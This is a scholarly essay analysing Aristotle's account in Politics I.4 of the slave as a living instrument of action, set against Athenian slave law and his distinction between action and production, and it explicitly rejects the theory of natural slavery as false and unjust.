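# Aristotle's slave as a living instrument of action, and the comparison with AI agents

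## The Greek household and Aristotle's two kinds of doing

In the first book of his *Politics*, Aristotle (384–322 BCE) describes the slave as a living possession, an instrument that helps its owner to act rather than to produce goods. He argues in a single line that life is action and not production, and that the slave therefore assists with action. Roman lawyers, medieval theologians and modern philosophers later took up the idea of a human being as someone else's instrument. Aristotle's argument is hard to follow without some knowledge of the Greek household, the law that governed slaves, and the distinction between action and production, which he explains in a different work.

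### Why a book on the city begins with the household

The *Politics* is a work in eight books about the polis, the self-governing Greek city such as Athens or Sparta. (*Politics* I.4 means Book I, chapter 4.) Aristotle wrote it, or at least worked on it, while he lived in Athens as a resident alien between 335 and 323 BCE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Political Theory* (1998). Nobody can date the individual books, because no explicit evidence survives. The books are loosely connected, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Characteristics and Problems of Aristotle’s Politics* compares them to a set of essays or lectures that a later editor may have put together.

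At the start of Book I, Aristotle argues that a statesman, a king, the head of a household and a master of slaves rule in ways that differ in nature. He disagrees with people who think these rulers differ only in how many people they govern. To support his view, he breaks the city into its smallest parts and looks at who rules whom in each.

For Aristotle, the smallest parts of the city are pairs of people who cannot do without each other. Man and woman come together to have children, and natural ruler and natural subject so that both may survive. These pairs make up the household, which supplies everyday wants. Several households form a village, and several villages form a city, which comes into existence so that people can live and continues so that they can live well. A complete household contains slaves as well as free people and has three relations: master and slave, husband and wife,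 and father and children. Aristotle adds the art of getting wealth as a possible further element, then discusses master and slave first.

Slavery therefore enters the *Politics* as one example of a kind of rule. In Book III Aristotle says that a master rules chiefly for his own sake and only incidentally for the slave's, whereas a father rules for the sake of his children. Heath (2008), in *Aristotle on natural slavery*, points out that Book I is really about the variety of political authority, so Aristotle gives only a sketch of slavery, "full of gaps and apparent inconsistencies". That is a reason for caution when an argument relies heavily on one sentence of I.4.

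### Slaves in Athenian law

Slaves in Aristotle's Athens were legal property. Lewis, in *Slavery and Manumission*, defines slavery as the ownership of human beings and reconstructs the Athenian rules, chiefly from court speeches. An owner could put a slave to any occupation, hire the slave out and keep the income, sell the slave or leave the slave to his heirs. He could beat or sexually abuse a slave with impunity. One litigant tells the court that he threatened a slave woman with torture and the mill. It is uncertain whether an owner could lawfully kill a slave, since one speaker insists that this required official permission, while another speech suggests that the killer had only to perform a ritual of purification. Courts generally admitted a slave's testimony only if it was given under torture, which the owner could allow or refuse. Lewis knows of no case in which such torture took place.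 Some slaves lived apart from their owners, paid them a fixed sum and kept the rest of their earnings, but had no legal title to what they kept. When the Athenian state seized the property of Adeimantus, it took his slave Aristarchus, a leather worker, and everything Aristarchus had.

The owner was also liable for what the slave did. One man who bought a slave named Midas found that he had taken on Midas's debts of five talents, a ruinous amount. This liability was useful because Greek law had no general concept of agency, by which a free person could make a contract that bound his employer to somebody else. Lewis argues that slaves largely filled this gap by doing business on their owners' behalf, both abroad and at home.

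Slaves had a little protection. A slave could take refuge in the Theseion, the sanctuary of the hero Theseus, and ask to be sold to a different owner, though nobody knows how often this succeeded. Athens also had a law against *hybris*, roughly insolent and degrading abuse, that covered slaves as victims. Scholars dispute its purpose. Lewis follows the orator Aeschines, who told a jury that the law targeted a type of antisocial behaviour and did not exist to protect slaves. Lewis adds that a ban on masters abusing their own slaves would be hard to reconcile with the plentiful evidence that masters routinely beat them. Fisher, in *Whose Honour?*, thinks this view gives too little weight to the slave as a victim. Speakers in court invited sympathy for humiliated slaves and former slaves, and the city voted honours to a few of the slaves it owned, so Athenians apparently thought some slaves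 had an honour that abuse could injure. Fisher grants that this may have made little difference to slaves' lives. On either reading, a slave had no right that he himself could enforce in court against his master.

### The opponents of slavery, and the natural slave

In I.3 Aristotle reports that some people, whom he does not name, thought slavery unjust because it is contrary to nature and only law makes one person a slave and another free. Schofield, in *Ideology and Philosophy in Aristotle's Theory of Slavery*, connects these critics with the sophists, the professional teachers of the period, some of whom contrasted nature with convention. The rhetorician Alcidamas said that nature had made nobody a slave, and the comic poet Philemon wrote that a slave has the same flesh as anyone else. Schofield finds very little other sign of unease about slavery in Greek literature up to Aristotle's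 time, so the critics were probably few and their view far from ordinary opinion.

Aristotle agrees with the critics of slavery that a form of rule is just when it accords with nature, but they disagree about whether slavery ever does. The philosopher Joseph Karbowski observes that the opinions in I.3 set the agenda for the chapters that follow, although Aristotle works out his own account of the natural slave before he returns to the critics in I.6. There he concedes that they are right in a way. By the custom of war, captives belong to the victors, but a victor may have started the war unjustly or captured people of the highest rank. Captives in such cases are slaves by law but not by nature.

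In Aristotle's theory, a natural slave is a human being who can follow another person's reasoning but cannot deliberate for himself. Aristotle believed that non-Greeks were generally natural slaves, and that slavery benefits such people because the master supplies the foresight they lack. The theory is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Aristotle gives no evidence that anyone has this inability to deliberate. Heath, who has tried hard to find a coherent version of the theory, says that no human beings fit it and that enslaving anyone who did would still be unjust. Aristotle used the theory to defend slavery, and so did later defenders of slavery.

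### Action and production

The claim that the slave assists with action depends on a distinction between making and doing that Aristotle hardly explains in the *Politics*. He sets it out in the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, his main treatise on the good life. Some things, such as the truths of geometry, cannot be other than they are, and nobody deliberates about them. The things that can be otherwise include what people make and what people do. Aristotle says that making and doing differ in kind and that neither is part of the other. He treats the distinction as already familiar from discussions outside his school, which may be why he says so little about it in *Politics* I.4.

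Aristotle's example of production is building. The builder has an art (*techne*), a capacity to make things by reasoning correctly about how to make them. His art brings into existence something that might not have existed. The source of the house is in the builder, whereas a tree grows by itself. The end of building is the house, so the builder stops once it is finished. As Heath explains, any value production has comes from its product. The art of building therefore enables someone who wants a house to build one, but judging whether a house is worth having takes practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the capacity to deliberate well about how to live.

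Action is different because "good action itself is its end". Suppose a man is keeping money for a friend and returns it because that is the just thing to do. The friend gets his money back, but the man's end was to act justly, and he did that in returning it. A builder's end, by contrast, is a house, which is separate from the act of building.

Aristotle adds that in an art, a person who errs on purpose is better than one who errs by accident, while in practical wisdom he is worse. A builder who deliberately lays a crooked wall may still be an excellent builder, but a man who deliberately cheats his friend is a worse man than one who miscounts the money.

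Aristotle says in the same book that a product is never an end without qualification, since people make things for the sake of something else, as they build a house to live in. He also treats household management as a branch of practical wisdom. People credit Pericles, the Athenian statesman, with practical wisdom, he says, because they think that a man good at managing a household or a city can see what is good for human beings. Running a household therefore counts as action rather than making, even though every household needs things that somebody has to make.

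In the ninth book of the *Metaphysics*, his work on being and its causes, Aristotle draws a related contrast by asking whether a verb's present and perfect tenses are true at the same time. Someone who is seeing has already seen, and someone who is living well has already lived well. But someone who is building a house has not yet built it, and a patient in the middle of a cure is not yet cured. Aristotle calls doings such as seeing, thinking and living *energeiai* ("actualities" in W. D. Ross's translation). They are complete at every moment and have no goal that, once reached, requires them to stop. He calls doings such as building, learning and losing weight *kineseis* ("movements"), which are incomplete for as long as they go on. In this passage he reserves the word action, at least in its full sense, for doings that already contain their end.

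The test of tenses helps with the claim that life is action, because living passes it and nobody lives in order to have a finished life as a separate object at the end. But the two contrasts do not quite match. Walking and learning fail the test although neither makes an artefact. Returning a deposit also seems to fail it, since a man on his way to return the money has not yet returned it, yet the *Ethics* counts this sort of thing as action. The passage's standing is also uncertain. Burnyeat (2022), in *Kinēsis vs. energeia*, calls it "in (but not of)" the *Metaphysics*, meaning that it does not belong where it now stands. Aristotle does not apply the test in I.4, so the *Ethics* is the safer guide to that chapter, and the *Metaphysics* supports the narrower point that living is not a process of manufacture.

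### The Greek words

English versions of these texts vary a good deal, and some of the differences affect the argument. Ross translates *poiesis* and *praxis* as "making" and "acting", while Harris Rackham's translation of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1926) has "making" and "doing". The version in Toronto Metropolitan University's *The Intellectual Virtues* uses "production" and "action" alongside "making" and "doing".

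*Organon*, the Greek word for instrument, is related to *ergon*, "work", and means a thing used to do some work. Cornell College's classroom handout *Aristotle on types of tools* translates it as "tool", which suits a rudder better than a hand. Greek writers also used *organon* for parts of the body, which is where English gets "organ", and Aristotle even counts a ship's lookout man as the pilot's *organon*. "Instrument", Benjamin Jowett's choice in his translation of the *Politics*, covers all of these cases without suggesting something from a workshop.

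Aristotle divides instruments into *apsycha* and *empsycha*. Both words contain *psyche*, which the Cornell handout explains as breath, life or spirit; the prefix *a-* means "without", and *em-* means "in". "Ensouled" is the literal translation of *empsychon*, but it may make an English reader think of an immortal soul, whereas Aristotle says plants have a *psyche* too. "Animate" follows the Greek by way of the Latin *anima*, but in English it can suggest mere movement. "Living" is plainer but loses the link to the soul, which becomes important when Aristotle compares the master to a soul and the slave to a body. Fisher translates Aristotle's phrase for the slave in I.4 as "animate property", where Jowett has "a living possession". In Fisher's translation of a passage in the *Ethics*, the slave is a "living tool" and a tool is an "inanimate slave".

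The noun in that phrase is *ktema*, a thing that someone has acquired. Jowett uses "possession" for the single item and "property" for the whole stock. Acquiring is different from using (*chresis*). Wearing a coat and sleeping in a bed are *chresis* and produce nothing further, whereas using a shuttle produces cloth. In I.7 Aristotle says that a master's business as master is to use slaves, not to acquire them.

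*Hyperetes* means an assistant, a person who carries out another's orders. Jowett translates it as "servant" in the discussion of the arts and as "minister" in the conclusion about the slave. Readers of his translation can easily miss that Aristotle uses the same word for the craftsman's assistant and for the slave who assists with action.

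## The argument of Politics I.4, step by step

In about thirty-five lines of Greek, Aristotle moves from the property a household needs to a definition of the natural slave. Scholars cite these lines as 1253b23–1254a17, using the page, column and line numbers of Immanuel Bekker's nineteenth-century edition. Aristotle runs premises, examples and conclusions together, but the list below separates them and begins each conclusion with "So".

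1. Nobody can live well, or live at all, without necessities, and property supplies them.
2. An art with a definite task needs its own instruments, and household management is no different.
3. Instruments are either lifeless or living. A ship's pilot has a lifeless instrument in the rudder and a living one in the lookout, because in the arts an assistant counts as a kind of instrument.
4. So a possession is an instrument for living, and property is a set of such instruments.
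5. So a slave is a living possession.
6. An assistant is an instrument "before" other instruments. If every instrument could do its own work, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves.
7. What people ordinarily call instruments are instruments of production, but a possession is an instrument of action. A shuttle yields something besides its use, whereas a coat or a bed yields only its use.
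8. Production and action differ in kind, and both need instruments.
9. So the instruments of production and of action must differ in kind too.
10. Life is action and not production.
11. So the slave is an assistant with the things for action.
12. People speak of a possession as they speak of a part, and a part belongs wholly to the thing it is part of.
13. So the slave belongs wholly to the master, while the master is only the slave's master and does not belong to him.
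14. So a natural slave is a human being who by nature belongs to someone else. A human being belongs to someone else if he is a possession, and a possession is an instrument for action that is separable from its owner.

Suppose that on a cold morning an Athenian is going to the Assembly, the citizens' meeting that voted on public business, and his slave lays out his cloak. The Athenian cannot get through the winter without clothes (step 1). Running his house takes instruments, as steering a ship does, and the cloak is a lifeless instrument and the slave a living one (2–5). The cloak cannot move by itself, so somebody has to fetch it from the chest (6). Weaving produced the cloak, but wearing it produces nothing further (7–9). Dressing and going out are part of the man's life, and life is action, so the slave who handles the cloak is assisting with a thing for action (10–11). The slave belongs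 to the Athenian, as the cloak does, but the Athenian does not belong to the slave (12–13). The slave is a natural slave if he belongs to another by nature, but a slave only by law if he is a free man whom raiders captured and sold (14).

### Pilots, lookouts and assistants

The comparison between the household and the arts is rather loose. In *The Politics of Aristotle*, his 1885 notes to his translation, Jowett contrasts arts with a definite task, such as the pilot's and the carpenter's, with politics and household management, which are ill defined. The pilot's task determines what his instruments are, since a rudder steers a ship and a cushion does not. The household's task is to keep its members alive and living well, and almost anything a family owns might help with that. Plato had already noticed this difficulty in a passage of the *Statesman* that Jowett cites, where a speaker grants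 that one could plausibly call everything in the world an instrument for doing something. We can therefore easily agree that possessions are instruments for living, but we learn little about them from that.

Step 5 assumes, without argument, that slaves are property. Karbowski (2013), in *Aristotle's Scientific Inquiry into Natural Slavery*, calls this the working assumption of the chapter. Slaves were property under Athenian law, so few of Aristotle's readers would have objected, but the assumption does not follow from the comparison with the pilot, whose lookout might be a free man working for pay. Borçin (2024), in *Rethinking Natural Slavery in Aristotle*, adds that Aristotle says in the *Ethics* that we do many things by means of friends, and concludes that calling a person an instrument does not make him a lower species. But as Schofield observes, a friend is not at our entire disposal,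 whereas a slave is. The lookout shows that one person can serve as another's instrument for a particular task, but not that one person may own another.

Translators disagree about the phrase "an instrument before instruments". C. D. C. Reeve has "tools for using tools". W. Ellis, in an older translation, makes the assistant "more valuable than any other instrument". Jowett has "takes precedence of" and rejects "instead of" in a note. He explains that the slave comes before the instruments he uses because the slave links them to his master and sets them in motion. Karbowski prefers the literal "before" and calls the slave a second-order instrument, since a broom needs somebody to push it. Jowett also points out that Aristotle uses the same phrase of the human hand in *Parts of Animals*, his treatise on animal anatomy, because the hand can take hold of any other instrument and so counts as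 many instruments. The hand and the slave both put other instruments to work, so the parallel supports Jowett and Karbowski against Ellis.

### The shuttle that weaves by itself

To explain why anyone needs assistants, Aristotle imagines instruments that could do their own work, either on command or by anticipating what people wanted. His examples are the statues of the legendary craftsman Daedalus, which were said to move by themselves, and the wheeled tripods that the god Hephaestus makes in Homer's *Iliad*, which roll into the assembly of the gods and home again. If shuttles wove cloth and plectrums played the lyre by themselves, Aristotle says, master craftsmen would not need assistants and masters would not need slaves.

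The shuttle looks out of place here because Aristotle is about to use it as his model of an instrument of production, to argue that the slave serves action instead. A shuttle that wove by itself would replace the weaver's assistant, but it would not do a household slave's work, such as fetching a cloak. Jowett thinks Aristotle gets confused. On his reading, Aristotle wants to separate the household slave from the artisan, but the phrase "instrument before instruments" suggests someone who helps with production, and Aristotle changes his point of view "without marking the transition".

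Jowett is right about the shuttle, but Aristotle's other examples suit the household better. Hephaestus's tripods are furniture, and they make nothing by rolling into the assembly. Even the plectrum is a doubtful instrument of production. The test Aristotle is about to apply is whether anything results besides the use, and playing the lyre leaves nothing behind, so the plectrum belongs with the coat. The sentence also has two conclusions, one about craftsmen and one about masters, and the cloak example fits the one about masters. If the cloak came out of its chest whenever its owner wanted it, he would not need a slave to lay it out.

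Steps 7 to 11 don't depend on the conditional, so Aristotle could have left it out and still concluded that the slave assists with action. The conditional explains why a household needs living instruments, but this need does not show that slavery is just. A man who wants his cloak fetched could send his son or a hired servant. Aristotle also doesn't say that self-moving instruments would make slavery wrong. On his theory natural slaves are better off with a master, so they would still be natural slaves in a world of self-weaving shuttles, although their masters would have little work for them.

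### Coats, beds and shuttles

In step 7 Aristotle contrasts possessions with instruments of production, as if nothing could be both. But Greek women and slaves wove cloth at home, so an ordinary household owned shuttles as well as coats. If "possession" means anything the household owns, then a shuttle is a possession, and not all possessions are instruments of action. If it means only what people use in living without making anything, then possessions are instruments of action by definition, but a master's legal ownership of a slave no longer shows that the slave is a possession in that sense. Aristotle needs the broad meaning to make the slave a possession in step 5 and the narrow one to make him an instrument of action.

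Jowett notices a similar shift in how Aristotle uses the word "instrument". Aristotle first calls a possession an instrument for living, but a few lines later he contrasts possessions with instruments "commonly so called". Jowett thinks Aristotle could have treated possessions and instruments as different aspects of wealth, particularly since he defines wealth in I.8 as a number of instruments for households and cities.

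Aristotle might reply that what matters is how the household uses a thing. In I.8 he says that one art acquires the household's stores and another, household management, uses them. Roochnik (2008), in *Aristotle's Defense of the Theoretical Life*, explains a related argument in *Politics* VII.1. An external good such as money is like an instrument. It is worthless unless its owner spends it, and he can spend it well or badly. Judging how to spend it well takes practical wisdom, which concerns action and not making. On this view a possession is an instrument of action because using it well is part of living well. This is a reasonable account of what possessions are for, but a household can still use some of them, and some of its slaves, to make things.

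The inference from step 8 to step 9 has a similar weakness, because two activities can differ in kind and use the same instrument. A knife can cut leather in a workshop and meat at dinner. Aristotle knew this, since in I.2 he says that nature makes each thing for a single use, unlike the smiths who make the Delphian knife, and that an instrument is best when it serves one work and not many. Jowett takes the Delphian knife to be one that could serve other purposes besides cutting. Aristotle evidently thinks it is inferior, but it is still an instrument.

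He also says in I.2 that things are defined by their work and their power to do it, so that a dead hand is a hand only in name. If the same is true of instruments, then instruments of production and instruments of action differ in kind because their work does. But one object may perform both functions. A slave who lays out a cloak in the morning and turns a millstone in the afternoon would be first an instrument of action and then one of production. Aristotle also calls the hand an instrument before instruments because it is many instruments, so if the slave resembles the hand, we should expect him to do many kinds of work. Step 9 therefore supports a conclusion about what a slave is doing when he serves at home, but Aristotle wants a conclusion about what a slave is.

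Aristotle's own examples of instruments of action include the coat and the bed, which are lifeless, so calling the slave an instrument of action does not distinguish him from a bed. "Living possession" is narrower but still covers a riding horse or a watchdog, so Aristotle must add that the slave is a human being. Being human is not enough without being owned, since we also act through friends. The distinction between action and production separates the slave only from shuttles and, if the argument works, from people who help craftsmen make things.

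### "Life is action"

Aristotle says that life is action and not production, but he does not explain what he means by "life". He could mean being alive, the daily running of a household, or a life of chosen acts, such as speaking in the Assembly or treating a friend justly.

Taking "life" to mean being alive fits the beginning of the chapter, where Aristotle says that nobody can live at all without necessities. It also fits his use of the word *zoe*, which usually means being alive, when he calls a possession an instrument for living. But being alive is not action in his sense. Plants are alive, and he says in the *Ethics* that animals have perception but no share in action. The test of tenses in the *Metaphysics* gives a good reason to deny that living is production, but no reason to count digestion as an action like returning a deposit.

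A life of chosen acts fits the word "action" best, because Aristotle holds that action in the full sense requires choice. Borçin cites two supporting passages. In *Politics* III.9 Aristotle says that there could not be a city of slaves or animals, because they have no share in happiness or in a life guided by choice. In the tenth book of the *Ethics* he says that nobody grants a slave a share in happiness without also granting him a share in life. Slaves are alive, so "life" there must mean more than being alive. The Greek word is *bios*, as in "life is action". The examples in I.4 fit this sense poorly, however, because people use beds mainly for sleeping, and they make no choices while asleep.

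Daily conduct fits both the word *bios* and the examples. *Bios* often means a course or way of life, which includes dressing, dining, sleeping and going out to meet people. Jowett comes close to this sense when he explains that the household slave assists with action "because he ministers to his master's life". This reading stretches the word "action", since putting on a cloak would hardly count in the *Ethics* as action of the kind that shows a man's character. But a man can dress for the Assembly or for a burglary, and the cloak then has a part in what he does well or badly.

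Aristotle argues that a possession is an instrument for life, that life is action, and therefore that a possession is an instrument for action. The conclusion does not follow if "life" means being alive in the first premise and chosen conduct in the second. (The change from *zoe* to *bios* does not prove that Aristotle changed the meaning, since Greek writers do not keep the two words strictly apart.) Aristotle could answer that whatever keeps a man alive also serves his conduct, because he must be alive to act. That is true, but by the same reasoning the shuttle is for action too, because it is used to make cloth, the cloth becomes a coat, and the coat serves the man who wears it to the Assembly. Aristotle himself says in the *Ethics* that people make things for the sake of something further.

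To exclude the shuttle, Aristotle must limit "for action" to what people use directly in living, with no product in between. If "life" also means daily conduct in both premises, the argument is consistent, and laying out the cloak counts as assisting with action. But some ordinary household work doesn't count. In I.7 he includes cookery among the things slaves learn, and cooking produces a dinner, which is separate from the activity of cooking.

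Aristotle also argues for his conclusion more briefly, without mentioning life. A slave is a possession, and a possession is an instrument of action, so a slave is an instrument of action. But this argument depends on the double meaning of "possession", so it is no more secure than the longer one.

### Whose action the slave's work is

At 1254a8 Aristotle calls the slave *hyperetes ton pros ten praxin*, literally "assistant of the things towards action". Jowett's translation, "the minister of action", is smoother but suggests that the slave takes part in the action itself. The Greek allows two readings, and in neither does Aristotle say that the slave acts. The slave may be someone who helps with the things for action, for example by fetching cloaks and making beds. Or he may be one of those things, like the cloak and the bed. Reeve's translation, which Karbowski quotes, follows the second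 reading and puts slaves "in the class of things having to do with action".

This leaves the question of who acts when the slave lays out the cloak. Karbowski, following John Cooper, holds that the slave is an active agent in relation to the lifeless instruments he handles, but only an instrument of the master, who is the primary agent. Borçin similarly describes the slave as a living instrument that advances the master's actions. Both treat the master as acting through the slave, much as a man moves a stone with a stick.

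A passage in *Politics* VII.3 (1325b21–23) seems to support them. Aristotle is weighing the political life against the philosophical life. Roochnik explains that these are the two candidates left once everyone has agreed that the best life is a life of virtue. Some people object that a philosopher does nothing. Aristotle replies that thinking is a kind of action, and that even with outward acts, we say that those who direct them by thought act most fully. He calls these people *architektones*, master builders, the word he uses in I.4 for the craftsmen who would need no assistants if shuttles wove by themselves. Applied to the household, the remark implies that the master who decides to go out and orders his cloak acts more fully than the slave who brings it.

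But "most fully" is a comparison, so the slave may still act to some lesser degree. Aristotle allows slaves a little virtue, enough to keep them from failing at their work through cowardice or lack of self-control, and it is hard to see how someone who did nothing of his own could be cowardly. The passage also doesn't fit well with the way rich households were run. In I.7 Aristotle says that men who can afford it leave their slaves to a steward and spend their time on politics or philosophy. Such stewards were often slaves themselves. If the person who directs the work by thought acts most fully, then the household's actions belong more to the steward who plans the day than to the absent master. Schofield argues that skills in directing work, such as running a farm, would be inconsistent with a natural slave's inability to deliberate, and that Aristotle never attributes them to natural slaves.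 That keeps the theory consistent, but it means that many actual stewards were not natural slaves.

That morning the slave lays out the cloak, and the master then wears it to the Assembly. The remark in VII.3 concerns the laying out, which the master directs and somebody else carries out. The wording of I.4 fits the wearing better, since Aristotle says that the use of a coat is wearing it, and the slave has no part in that beyond making it easier. On this reading, the slave's work is not itself the master's action, but serves an action that the master then performs himself.

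Karbowski gives a similar account of the slave's function, although he also calls the master the primary agent of the chores. He says that slaves give their masters leisure by doing the household's necessary tasks. Lowe, in *Aristotle's Defense of Slavery*, takes the phrase "tools for action" to mean that a man keeps a slave so that he can act in certain ways, in this case as a contemplative citizen, and not merely to have more belongings. This fits I.7 well, but in I.4 Aristotle mentions neither citizenship nor contemplation, and his examples are a coat and a bed. I.4 supports the general point that slaves make their masters' activities possible, but Lowe takes the particular activities from elsewhere.

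### Belonging to another

Karbowski explains the last part of the argument, on ownership, as a point about the Greek genitive, the case that expresses "of". If a hand is part of a man, we may say simply that the hand is the man's, but not that the man is the hand's. Likewise, a slave is not only his master's slave but simply his master's, whereas the master is the slave's master but not simply the slave's. Jowett puts the result more bluntly, saying that the master has an existence of his own but the slave's individuality is lost in his master.

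The grammar reflects this asymmetry but cannot justify it. We call a lookout the pilot's lookout without inferring that he belongs to the pilot, because the pilot does not own him. People draw that inference about slaves only because they already regard them as property. The asymmetry still matters a great deal to Aristotle's account of justice. In the fifth book of the *Ethics* he says that a possession, and a child until it reaches a certain age and becomes separate, is like a part of oneself, and that nobody can be unjust to himself. If a slave belongs wholly to his master in this way, the master cannot strictly do him an injustice.

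Aristotle also says that a possession is separable from its owner, whereas a hand cannot be separated and remain a hand. The slave can walk to the market while his master stays at home. Wayne Ambler, whom Borçin quotes, counts this among the requirements that make the idea of a natural slave incoherent, since the slave must be a natural part of his master and yet separable from him. The two requirements may be compatible if "part" describes whose the slave is and "separable" describes where he can be. But then the comparison with a part supports Aristotle's argument less than he needs, because a hand belongs to a man by being joined to him and working as part of his body, and the slave is not joined to his master. In I.6 Aristotle goes further and calls the slave a living but separated part of the master's body.

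### A definition without a proof that anyone fits it

Aristotle ends with the definition in step 14. Karbowski notices that the words "by nature" do not appear until this point. The earlier steps describe slaves in ordinary Greek households, who were living property and did chores for their owners. Step 14 defines the natural slave as a human being who has that status by nature. Strictly speaking, this definition does not follow from the earlier steps, because it adds the condition "by nature" to the features they describe.

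Karbowski calls the result a nominal definition, a term used in interpreting Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics*, his work on scientific knowledge. There Aristotle says that we should find out whether a thing exists before we ask what it is. But to look for something, we need some idea of what would count as finding it. An account of what its name signifies gives us this without implying that the thing exists. If it does exist, we can go on to a deeper definition that gives its cause. Aristotle's example is thunder, which we may define first as a noise in the clouds and later as the noise of fire being quenched there. If the thing does not exist, as Aristotle thinks is true of void, the account of its name is the only definition available.

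Karbowski gives three reasons for reading I.4 in this way. First, apart from the words "by nature", the chapter's definition contains only what any Greek would have recognised about slaves. Second, Aristotle does not claim to have shown that anyone satisfies the definition, and he opens I.5 by asking whether anyone does. Third, he begins by dividing instruments into lifeless and living, and Karbowski argues that for Aristotle division is a preliminary step in inquiry. One difficulty is that Aristotle says at 1254a13 that the slave's "nature" is now clear, and he normally speaks of a thing's nature only when he thinks the thing exists. It is possible, as Karbowski tentatively suggests, that Aristotle means the features that go with the name rather than the underlying cause.

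Borçin also takes the passage as a preliminary account, to which I.5 adds a second, but she uses it to answer some interpreters who think that Aristotle regards natural slaves as less than human. She replies that he defines the natural slave as a human being, using the word *anthropos* (human being) three times in a few lines. Her point is convincing as an account of what Aristotle believed, but it does not make the theory any less harsh, since he is claiming that some human beings are by nature other people's property.

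If the definition is preliminary, every step of I.4 could be sound without settling whether any natural slaves exist. Aristotle says in I.5 that they do, and he is wrong. By his own standards, then, the definition of the natural slave is like the definition of void, an account of a name that applies to nothing.

There is also a gap between the two accounts, because I.5 does not connect the natural slave's limited share in reason to action rather than production. A person who could follow reasoning but not deliberate could work a loom under instruction just as well as lay out a cloak, and Aristotle says in the same chapter only that slaves, like tame animals, help with their bodies to supply the needs of life. So even if I.5 had shown that some people are slaves by nature, it would not have shown that their natural work is to assist with action.

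## The slave as body and the master as soul

Aristotle also compares master and slave with soul and body, and the comparison might supply the link between slavery and action that I.5 leaves out. If a man's body exists so that he can act, and his slave is a separate part of his body, then the slave also exists so that his master can act. Aristotle never sets out this argument in full, but he states each premise somewhere in the *Politics* or in his works on living things.

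### The comparison in the *Politics*

Aristotle prepares the comparison in I.2, before he defines the slave. He says that nature intends whatever can foresee with its mind to rule, and whatever can carry out that foresight with its body to obey. Both need this arrangement to survive. For example, the master knows in autumn that the household will want firewood, and the slave has the strength to cut it. Aristotle also quotes Hesiod's line about getting a house, a wife and an ox for the plough, and adds that the ox is the poor man's slave. Heath thinks the remarks on foresight describe the earliest stage of society, when isolated households were trying to stay alive. He is cautious about applying them to households in a city, where people can also aim to live well. If Heath is right, Aristotle claims in I.2 that the slave helps his master to survive, but not yet that the slave helps him to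 act.

In I.5 Aristotle starts from the principle that wherever parts make up a single whole, one part rules and another obeys. He applies this even to lifeless things, such as a musical mode. In a living creature the soul rules the body. Aristotle says we should look for nature's intentions in people who are in the best condition, not in vicious people, whose bodies often seem to rule their souls.

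Aristotle then distinguishes two kinds of rule within a person. The soul's rule over the body is *despotic*, from the Greek *despotes*, a master of slaves. In Ellis's translation, "the soul governs the body as the master governs his slave". The intellect, by contrast, rules the appetites as a statesman or a king rules. A man can raise his arm just by deciding to, but he may have to argue with himself to refuse a third cup of wine. Aristotle concludes that people are slaves by nature if they differ from others as much as a body differs from a soul, or an animal from a human being. He means people whose best work is what they do with their bodies.

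Aristotle thus describes the soul's rule over the body by comparing it to slavery, and then defends slavery by comparing it to the soul's rule over the body. Plato had already compared the soul to a master in the *Phaedo*, where Socrates says that nature appoints the body to serve and the soul to rule. Aristotle's argument is not strictly circular, because he has a separate reason for thinking that the soul ought to rule: a person comes to harm when the body rules instead. But he gives no evidence here that some people differ from others as a body differs from a soul. Schofield points out that Aristotle moves straight from soul and body to the difference between a master's rule and a statesman's, which is his real concern in Book I. This may be why Aristotle does not mention action or production here.

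In I.5 Aristotle compares the slave to a body, but in I.6 (1255b9–12) he calls the slave part of his master, "a living but separated part of his bodily frame". He argues that a master who abuses his authority therefore harms himself as well as his slave, because the same thing benefits a part and its whole, or a body and its soul. Here the slave is more like an extra limb, which is consistent with I.5 if the master's soul rules the slave in the same way that it rules the master's own arms and legs.

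### Master and slave in the two *Ethics*

Aristotle compares master and slave to soul and body in his discussions of friendship in both the *Eudemian Ethics* and the *Nicomachean Ethics*. In *Eudemian Ethics* VII.9 (1241b17–24), he explains what makes a relationship a *koinonia*, a partnership between people who have something in common. Every partnership rests on some form of justice. But a soul and its body, a craftsman and his instrument, and a master and his slave do not form partnerships, because "they are not two" (Rackham's translation, quoted in Pasanek's 2011 collection of metaphors for the mind). Each pair has a single good, which belongs to the member for whose sake the pair exists.

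Aristotle then says that the body is an instrument the soul is born with, the slave is like a part and a detachable instrument of his master, and an instrument is like a lifeless slave. Rackham's translation omits "detachable" (*aphaireton*), which marks the main difference between a slave and a body. Medieval theologians later illustrated this difference with a hand and a staff. The Greek text is also uncertain just after "they are not two", where Rackham has Aristotle say that the subordinate member is a part of the other and "not one itself". *Is Natural Slavery Beneficial?* (Lockwood 2007) translates the passage in the same way, but follows a nineteenth-century scholar's correction instead of the standard Oxford text. Aristotle denies that master and slave are two with or without this correction, but the further claim that the slave is not even one thing in his own right depends on it.

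In *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.11 (1161a32–b8) Aristotle uses the same three pairs to explain why there is little friendship under a tyranny, where the ruler and his subjects have nothing in common. The translation in *The Complete Aristotle* reads, "the slave is a living tool and the tool a lifeless slave". Aristotle thinks a man cannot be friends with a tool, a horse or an ox, or with a slave insofar as he is a slave.

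The table sets out these three pairs together with whole and part, the pair that Aristotle adds in *Politics* I.6.

| Pair | How the first is related to the second | What the two share | Can the second exist without the first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soul and body | The soul rules the body as a master rules a slave | One life | No, since a dead body is a body only in name |
| Craftsman and instrument | The craftsman uses the instrument | One task, such as sawing a plank | Yes, and another craftsman can use it |
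| Master and slave | The master gives orders and the slave carries them out | One benefit, which is chiefly the master's | Yes, and another master can buy him |
| Whole and part | The part belongs wholly to the whole | One good | No, since a severed hand is a hand only in name |

In all four pairs, the second member exists for the sake of the first. The last column shows where the analogy is weak. Slaves, like chisels, can exist without their users, but Aristotle's argument that whatever benefits the master benefits the slave depends on the slave being like a body or a hand.

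### What the biology adds

Aristotle's idea that a body is an instrument comes from his study of living things. In *On the Soul*, he defines the soul as the first actuality of a natural body that potentially has life. A "first actuality" is a capacity that someone has even when not using it, as a geometer still knows geometry while asleep. Such a body has organs. Even a plant has them, since its leaves shelter its fruit and its roots take in food as an animal's mouth does. Later (II.4, 415b18–20) he says that all natural bodies, of plants and animals alike, are instruments of the soul, since they exist for its sake.

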